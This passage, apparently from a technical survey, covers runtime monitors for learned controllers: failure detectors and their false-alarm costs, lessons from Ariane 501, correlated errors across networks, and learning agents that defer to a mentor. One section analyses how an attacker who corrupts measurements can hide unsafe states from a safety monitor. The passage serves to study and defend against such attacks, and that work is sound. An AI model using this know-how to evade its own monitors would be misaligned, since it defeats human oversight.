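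Saturation is usually better for accuracy, since a network can often tolerate one activation that is somewhat too small, while one NaN can ruin the whole output. NaN is better for a monitor because it shows that something went wrong, whereas a value saturated at 448 looks like any other number. Engineers can use saturation and still give the monitor a signal by counting how often values saturate and treating an unusual count as a warning.

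### Signs that a plausible command is wrong

When a command looks normal, engineers have to rely on indirect evidence of failure, most commonly how far the current situation is from the training data. If the situation is unlike anything in that data, the network's command is less trustworthy.

Measuring that distance takes some care. Suppose that in the training data a car's speed averages 20 metres a second with a standard deviation of 5, and its gap to the vehicle ahead averages 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10. The two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A speed of 30 with a gap of 60 metres is two standard deviations high on both counts, but it is a familiar combination. A speed of 30 with a gap of 20 metres is just as far from each average, but fast cars in the data almost never follow so closely. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

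d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current set of measurements, μ their average in the training data, and Σ the matrix that describes how they vary together. The familiar combination has a distance of about 2 and the dangerous one about 9.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to numbers from a network's last layer instead of raw sensor readings. The networks are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Another method, random network distillation, does not need the formula. Engineers create one network with random, fixed weights and train a second to match its outputs on familiar data. The match is worse on unfamiliar data, so the size of the error serves as the distance.

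The weakness of all these methods is that a controller can respond correctly to an unfamiliar input. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the colours in a robot's camera images, and the robot did not fail in any of 100 attempts. A detector of unfamiliar images could have raised a false alarm on every attempt.

Disagreement between networks is the other main source of evidence. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different starting points and compare their commands. On a familiar road, five networks might steer 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 degrees. In snow they might steer −6, −1, 2, 4 and 11 degrees, and such a wide spread is a good reason not to trust any of them. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe such ensembles as the long-standing standard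 approach, but too computationally demanding for their robots because every network has to run in every cycle.

Disagreement can also be harmless, because two sensible commands can point in opposite directions when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many possible movements from one network and measures their entropy, which stays low if the movements form a few tight groups and rises if they scatter. Agreement doesn't prove that a command is correct either, because networks that learned from the same data can make the same mistake.

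A check that needs less computation compares a network's successive plans. Many robot networks plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so the plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, something is probably wrong. Seligmann and colleagues combine this check with the Mahalanobis distance and raise an alarm if either score gets too high, which adds only one to three milliseconds to each decision. They concede that the combination can miss a robot that confidently stops or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction, because its movements are consistent and its surroundings familiar.

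Detecting such errors requires a judgement about the task itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic behaviour from failure to make progress, and uses a general vision-language model to detect failure to make progress. The method aims to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, and the paper acknowledges that the two categories may not cover every failure.

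### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers have to set the highest acceptable value. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this because it limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose engineers have recorded 50 successful runs and accept a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs. They note the highest score in each run, sort the 50 values from lowest to highest, and use the 46th as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, just under 10%.

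By the same arithmetic, a stricter limit on false alarms requires more successful runs. With ten, a new run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest of all, so no threshold based on those runs can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration runs for each of their real-world tasks. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 1,000 runs would take at least 999 successful runs.

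The guarantee limits alarms during successful runs but does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about catching failures would require examples of failure, which engineers often cannot collect safely or completely.

Worse, the guarantee lapses when conditions change, which is when a monitor matters most. Xu and colleagues tested robots that folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. They set thresholds on normal runs, then started the folding task with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, and swapped the usual white or grey cleaning towel for a green one. At times the detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly justified. New thresholds based on successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but engineers can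 prepare them only for changes they anticipate.

### How well the detectors work

Römer and colleagues tested their detector, FIPER, on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. It raised an alarm only when the robot's observations were unfamiliar and its planned movements were uncertain. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors in simulation, including a simple rule that raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. They tried this rule on two networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

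| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both signals required | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER, both required, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER, either signal enough | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| No-movement rule, OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 7% | 60% |
| No-movement rule, π0.5 | 52% | 7% | 59% |

The version of FIPER that detected every failure did so by flagging almost every run within moments of the start. Requiring both signals lowered the detection rate by 9 percentage points and removed most of the false alarms. Even the stricter threshold flagged a larger share of successful runs than the 1% to 10% Römer and colleagues had calibrated it for, probably in part because they had deliberately changed the conditions in many test runs.

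The no-movement rule looks better on false alarms, but much of its success comes from how the test defined failure. Every failed run lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, while successful runs ended earlier. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues showed that counting steps alone separated failed from successful runs perfectly. When they applied the no-movement rule to only the early part of each run, its ranking score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

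Detectors do much worse on failures unlike those they were built on. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a robot network's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to recognise the steps just before a failure. It reached a ranking score of 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle, but only 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. A comparison of the robot's movements under small changes to the image scored 0.496.

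Even the 0.972 overstates the classifier's performance, because the training and test runs started from the same positions. When Mahato and Ren set a threshold, the classifier still issued 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of those warnings may have been right, since the network also failed in 43% of its runs with nothing covered. But a person who gets about three warnings per run will soon stop paying attention to them.

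Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, tested detectors on tasks missing from the training data, using only the first quarter of each run. With one robot network, a leading earlier detector that used the network's internal values scored 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.59 on new ones. ActProbe, which uses only the robot's planned movements, scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on new tasks. When Huang and colleagues moved it from simulation to a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear and a milk carton, it judged 6 of 12 attempts correctly in one task and 5 of 12 in the other, about the same as chance. The two detectors it was compared with judged between 0 and 3 correctly.

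In these tests, a dropped block or a missed deadline counts as a failure, and few of the failures would have hurt anyone. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the same detectors would recognise a dangerous command.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the run to be saved. To find out when runs could still be saved, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stored the state of the simulation every few steps, restarted from each stored state many times and counted how often the robot succeeded. In 14 of 66 failed runs with OpenVLA-OFT, they found at least one state from which the network was likely to succeed by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a short scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go of any object it was holding and backed away. Whether a run could be saved therefore depended on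 the fallback as well as the network.

In runs that could still have succeeded, every monitor raised its alarm too late more than half the time, meaning that the network could no longer succeed by carrying on. Poor monitoring only partly explains this, because these runs went wrong so early that alarms at random moments would also have been late in about 73% of cases.

False alarms have a price too. Suppose every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, and let one restart cost 1 unit. In the OpenVLA-OFT test, stopping a doomed run immediately would have saved time worth about 0.23 units. Interrupting a good run cost about 1.24 units, for the restart and a fresh attempt, less the time the interrupted run still needed. There were 6.3 successful runs for every failure, so even a perfect detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of

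0.23 / (6.3 × 1.24) ≈ 2.9%

The limit on the false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 3.3% across both networks. Real monitors detect failures later and miss some, so their limit is even lower. On OpenVLA-OFT, the no-movement rule had a limit of 1% but a false-alarm rate of 7%. Another monitor, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 26.5% of new successful runs.

When an alarm triggered the scripted recovery, a milder response than a restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor did demonstrably better on the two main tests than a policy of never intervening. One monitor did lower the cost in three of six tests on deliberately weakened networks, and did best where 34% of runs failed.

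This calculation counts only time. If a failure could injure someone, stopping it would be worth far more than 0.23 of a restart, and many more false alarms would be acceptable. But the result would still depend on how often failures occur, and controllers good enough for public roads should fail much less often than these robots.

### One real alarm in 3,800

Suppose a car's learned controller makes 10 decisions a second and fails once in 100 hours. Its monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal decisions. Both figures are better than most of the results above, but if the false alarms were independent, the monitor would still raise at least one in about 45% of one-minute runs.

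In 100 hours the controller makes

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 decisions.

The monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms in that time and, on average, 0.95 real ones. About one alarm in 3,800 is real.

If each alarm halts the car, it stops for no reason every 100 seconds. With one minute to check and restart, it would stand still for 36 minutes for every hour of driving, and each stop in traffic would create a new hazard. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 3.6 million decisions to make false halts as rare as real failures, and all the detectors tested above have far higher rates.

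If each alarm instead slows the car slightly for two seconds, the car spends 2% of its time driving a little slower. Passengers may find this irritating, but the car remains usable. Slowing down also gives the monitor 20 more decisions to examine before the car has to do anything drastic. A monitor that is useless for triggering a halt can therefore still be quite acceptable for triggering a slowdown.

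Requiring several alarms in a row is an obvious improvement, but how much it helps depends on whether false alarms come singly or in bursts. The table compares independent false alarms with false alarms that each have a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next decision.

| Alarms required in a row | False triggers in 100 hours, independent | False triggers in 100 hours, in bursts | Added delay |
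|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | None |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1,800 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 900 | 0.2 seconds |

If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 28,000 hours, and nearly every trigger would be real. If they came in bursts, the car would still have nine false triggers an hour, and only about one trigger in 1,050 would be real. Bursts are more realistic, because low sun or an unusual lorry stays in view for many decisions. Engineers therefore cannot multiply the probabilities as if the decisions were independent.

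Waiting also makes the monitor more likely to miss a failure and delays the response. If the monitor has a 95% chance of catching each bad decision independently, it has an 86% chance of catching all of the first three. A longer failure gives it more chances, but one that lasts for only two decisions can never trigger the response. At 20 metres a second, the car travels four metres in the extra 0.2 seconds, so the fallback has to be able to stop it in four metres less.

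Experiments suggest that a monitor still benefits from a short memory. Römer and colleagues compared alarms based on a single moment with alarms based on scores summed over recent decisions. The single-moment alarms flagged most of the successful runs. Summing over recent decisions removed many of these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing over the entire run improved accuracy in some cases but made detection much slower.

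Combining different kinds of evidence can work better than repeating the same test, because a strange shadow that makes an image unfamiliar will not always make the robot's plans uncertain. But combining signals helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, and two detectors that use the same camera will often fail together.

A Simplex monitor avoids part of the problem because it checks only whether the fallback could still recover, regardless of the network's confidence. It will therefore not flag a wrong turn onto an empty road. Detectors of unfamiliar or inconsistent behaviour are better suited to such errors, for which slowing down or asking for confirmation is usually enough and a false alarm does little harm.

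## Faults nobody anticipated

A controller can halt or substitute a value only in response to an event that someone defined in advance. IEEE 754 defines five exceptions, and Ada raises an exception when one of its checks fails. Nobody foresaw that horizontal bias would overflow on Flight 501, but the designers of the language and the processor had foreseen overflow in general, so a response was ready. A network that steers left on a right-hand bend triggers none of these events, so neither response helps until someone thinks of that error and builds a test for it.

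When nobody anticipated the cause of a failure, handing control to a fallback has the best chance of working, because the Simplex switching rule holds even if the main controller issues random commands. But the rule assumes the sensor readings are correct, the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate, and the fallback works when needed. An unanticipated fault can make any of these assumptions false.

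### An assumption that stayed behind on Ariane 4

Le Lann traced the failure of Flight 501 to assumptions of this sort. The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the inertial units' software, but Le Lann called the label "software error" misleading. If engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, the flight would have failed in the same way, and he expected the Board would then have called it a hardware error.

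In Le Lann's analysis, the engineers left three things out of the requirements:

- **The range of horizontal velocity.** Physics determines this range, so a programmer cannot choose it. Nobody restated it for Ariane 5, and the space for horizontal bias stayed the size that suited Ariane 4.
- **When the alignment task should stop.** The people who designed the unit's task scheduler could not have guessed that it should end at lift-off.
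- **How a unit might fail.** The designers assumed, without writing it down, that a faulty unit would fall silent and that at most one would fail in a flight.

Le Lann proposed first stating each problem with the numbers left blank. Engineers would prove that a design works for any values within its stated conditions, and the customer would then fill in the figures for each new rocket. A blank for "maximum horizontal velocity" would be easier to notice than a limit implied by a 16-bit integer inherited from an earlier project.

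Le Lann wrongly wrote that horizontal bias determined the nozzle commands, when the Board had found that it served no purpose after lift-off. This error does not affect the argument about the variable's range. A more serious weakness is that the method relies on someone listing every relevant variable, and no proof can show that the list is complete. The method would probably still have saved Flight 501, because any sensible list for a rocket would include horizontal velocity.

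### The assumptions in a training set

Suppose developers record driving in one city from March to September. Their network learns from roads without snow, at local traffic speeds, through a camera at a certain height, but nobody writes "no snow" in the specification. If they later fit the network to a taller van in a colder city, they repeat the Ariane 5 mistake of relying on a good record from different conditions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper on AI for engineering and space operations, gives the example of a vision system trained on summer images, which may behave differently once the leaves change colour because it learned to rely on incidental cues.

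The comparison with Ariane fails in several ways. Ariane's missing assumption was a single number that anyone who thought to ask could have looked up. A training set's assumptions also involve combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so 100,000 recorded scenes cover less than a tenth of them. Any conditions nobody has named would add more combinations.

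A network also has no sharp limit like 32,767. It may work on inputs far outside its training data, as the robot did with recoloured camera images, or fail on an input that looks ordinary. Even a full description of the training data would not show where it stops working.

The developers of a network have one advantage over Ariane's engineers. Their training recordings still exist, so they can measure how many were made at night or above a certain speed. An outside reviewer of Ariane's source code would have found no explanation of why the engineers left horizontal bias unguarded.

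### Faults that hit every copy

The Board credited Ariane 5 with considerable redundancy. Le Lann disagreed and called two identical units the weakest form of redundancy imaginable. He argued that engineers should rely on identical units only if they have proved the design free of faults, and should otherwise use units of different designs. Nobody can yet prove this for a large neural network, so by this argument a learned controller needs a backup of a different design.

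A second network trained on the same recordings is a weak independent check on the first. If every lorry in the recordings is upright, both networks may misjudge an overturned one in the same way, and a monitor that compares them will not raise an alarm. Using the first network's own confidence as the monitor is worse because, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, it shares all the blind spots of the model it is meant to check.

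Even a well-designed monitor and fallback can fail together with the network if all three use the same sensor. The car that approached an obstacle at 20 metres a second had a monitor that handed over to the fallback at 41 metres. If the car's distance sensor reads 10 metres too far, the handover comes at a true distance of 31 metres. The fallback then brakes as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at 10 metres a second.

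*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, recommends fallbacks that do not rely on the failed components. This is sensible when the robot can detect which component has failed, but in the example above, every component appears to be working.

### How independently different designs fail

Industry experience supports using different designs. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and Ma on digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs. This experience does not show how independent those designs are.

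John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. It ran a million test cases on each of 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written separately by students at two universities. In 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together, far more than independent failures would have produced. Students working separately had evidently mishandled the same difficult inputs. Most failures still affected only one version, so a vote among several versions would have corrected them.

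Learned systems seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Answering questions differs too much from steering a car for the 60% figure to carry over to controllers, but it is a good reason not to assume that learned controllers make independent errors.

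Voting is much less effective when networks share even a small fraction of their errors. Suppose three networks vote on each decision, and each is wrong in 1,000 situations per million. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 3 situations per million. If all three share a tenth of their errors because of a gap in their common training data, the figure rises to about 102. Voting then reduces errors about tenfold, compared with about 300-fold when the errors are independent.

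Engineers can make a fallback more independent of the main controller by varying the sensors and the method as well as the network. A fallback that measures distance by radar and brakes according to a formula has little in common with a network that steers by camera. But both still use the same brakes, and the engineers may have assumed for both that the road will be dry.

### When the measurements are under attack

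A false measurement does the most harm when it looks normal. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) determined when a monitor can still protect a learned controller from false measurements. The controller balances load between the cells of a mobile phone network. Its monitor gets some of its data from customers' handsets and the rest from counters inside the base stations. The attacker can set up to q measurement channels to any values and can also influence the learned controller.

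This result also covers accidental faults. If a fault corrupts at most q channels, the attacker could have changed the measurements in the same way, so engineers have to limit the number of corrupted channels but do not have to list the causes.

To tolerate q corrupt channels, the monitor must be able to work out the state of the system after losing any 2q channels. If two sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, one of them may be corrupt, and they read 30 and 60 metres, no calculation can show which is right. With a third sensor, the two sound ones agree and outvote the corrupt one. Tolerating one corrupt sensor therefore takes three sensors, and tolerating two takes five. Le Lann gave the same rule for inertial units. Surviving f failures takes f + 1 units if failed units fall silent, but 2f + 1 if they may send wrong values. In the phone network the channels measure different things,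 so the monitor has to combine several readings over time with a model of the system.

Al-Eryani proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. Where it does not hold, an attacker can make a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, so no detector can tell them apart. The proof assumes an exact linear model, noiseless measurements, an immediate handover and a fixed set of corrupted channels. It also assumes that the monitor intervenes only after the state has crossed a set limit, and that the learned controller can push the system in the direction the attack hides.

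In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, Al-Eryani corrupted two channels, one more than the monitor could tolerate. A cell is overloaded when its load figure reaches 1.

| How the monitor handles conflicting explanations | Highest load figure | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts whichever one the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses the single best fit | 0.77 | Step 14 |
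| Switches as soon as they conflict | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Assumes the worst one that fits | 0.58 | Step 13 |

Choosing the best-fitting candidate state worked here, but it is not guaranteed to work. Acting on the worst candidate state is safe as long as the true state is among the candidates and the monitor updates its estimate. When Al-Eryani left out that update, the load reached 18.5. Assuming the worst also lets an attacker force the system into its fallback at will. That is tolerable in a phone network but may not be in a machine whose fallback is to stop in traffic.

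Trusted sensors help a great deal. With two base-station counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel. Adding a third made the counters alone enough to determine the state, so all six handset channels could be corrupt at once. Narrowing what the monitor has to check can also help. When the safety limit applied only to the total load, eight channels were enough to tolerate three corrupt ones.

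These figures come from simulations of a simplified network, and the calculated tolerance is sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of about 0.14% falsely raised the tolerance from one corrupt channel to three. The attack is also sensitive to such errors, and when the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of trials.

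In another test, the attacker used real handsets to overload a cell, without falsifying anything. The monitor had correct data and switched to the fallback on time. The fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period, but was too weak to do so with five.

### Acting without a known safe action

In the cases so far, engineers could define "safe" and provide a fallback. It is harder to decide how a learning system should act when nobody can do either. A system might face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A system that learns only by trying things cannot solve it, so they add a mentor, a person or trusted program that the system can ask for help.

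Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that holds many models of the world, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share β of the total probability, and rates each plan by its value in whichever of these models it turns out worst. It lets a mentor act instead if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

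The main safety theorem in "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" concerns events that have never happened. If the agent's pessimism parameter, β, is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event of this kind, although the mentor it sometimes defers to might. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

A robot that has never driven into a canal might have a model that matches the real world except that all reward ends forever once the robot enters the canal. Until the robot does so, the evidence fits this model as well as the true one, so the robot cannot rule it out. If β is high enough to include this model, driving into the canal has a worst-case value of zero, and the robot chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

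The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the gloomy model at the start. If w is one in 1,000, a β of 95% gives a limit of 50, which is useless for a probability. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes a β of 99.999%. The protection is therefore weakest for events whose gloomy models start with very little probability, so the designers' choice of starting probabilities does some of the work of a list. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should in practice make the true model much more probable.

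The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a program could recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. With a further assumption about the mentor's behaviour, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They don't say when either will happen, and the agent would need far too much computation to build unless its models were very simple.

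*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the many models with the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible loss grows in proportion to the difference between the situations. The agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only which action the mentor would take.

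This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. If there are 10,000 regions and the agent asks 100 times in a million steps, it has to guess in nearly every region and is wrong about half the time. If a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about four in a million.

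Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples, and that the agent is given the family of patterns it belongs to. The agent then follows the patterns that have predicted the mentor best, and asks the mentor whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. Over time, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. If no mentor is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application.

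The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions cannot be undone. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that ruins its chances of earning reward gets no credit for doing its best afterwards.

How often the agent must ask depends on how many numbers describe a situation. With ten numbers, the main term in the 2025 limit is T^(21/22) questions in T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 390 million questions in a billion steps, or more than three years of driving at ten decisions a second. An agent that began with recorded examples might need far fewer. The theorem also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and existing detectors are far from providing one.

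### Help that comes too late

In all of these theorems, the mentor answers before anything else happens. A car at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres in the two seconds a person might take to understand the question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that people are too slow to respond to many collisions and losses of balance, and leaves these to automatic protection. *Physical AI* adds that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait. But a safe way to wait is a known safe action, and the theory was meant to work without one.

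*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) accepts the objection for some urgent tasks but replies that a better result is often worth a short delay. One experiment supports this for slow work. Ten people did a memory task while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. According to *Physical AI*, a method called ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states, improved both the robots' results and the people's. However, a robot holding a peg can wait, and the method estimated the risk of failing the task, not of hurting anyone.

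The mentor need not be a person. Cohen and Hutter allow any policy already known to be safe, and a program can answer within milliseconds. Such a mentor is much like a Simplex fallback and has the same limits. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which proposes an agent that hands control to such mentors, notes that each mentor starts from the situation that earlier policies created. A mentor that would have been safe acting from the start may be unable to help once the agent has left the recoverable set.

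The agent can also ask for help earlier. A car that waits ten seconds for an answer travels 200 metres at 20 metres a second, but only 20 metres at 2 metres a second. Slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings gives a person time to help, as long as the traffic behind can slow down too.

Developers can get answers to some of the questions before the machine is in use by recording what the mentor does in thousands of simulated emergencies. The controller can then respond without waiting for anyone, but only in emergencies similar to the ones the developers thought to simulate.
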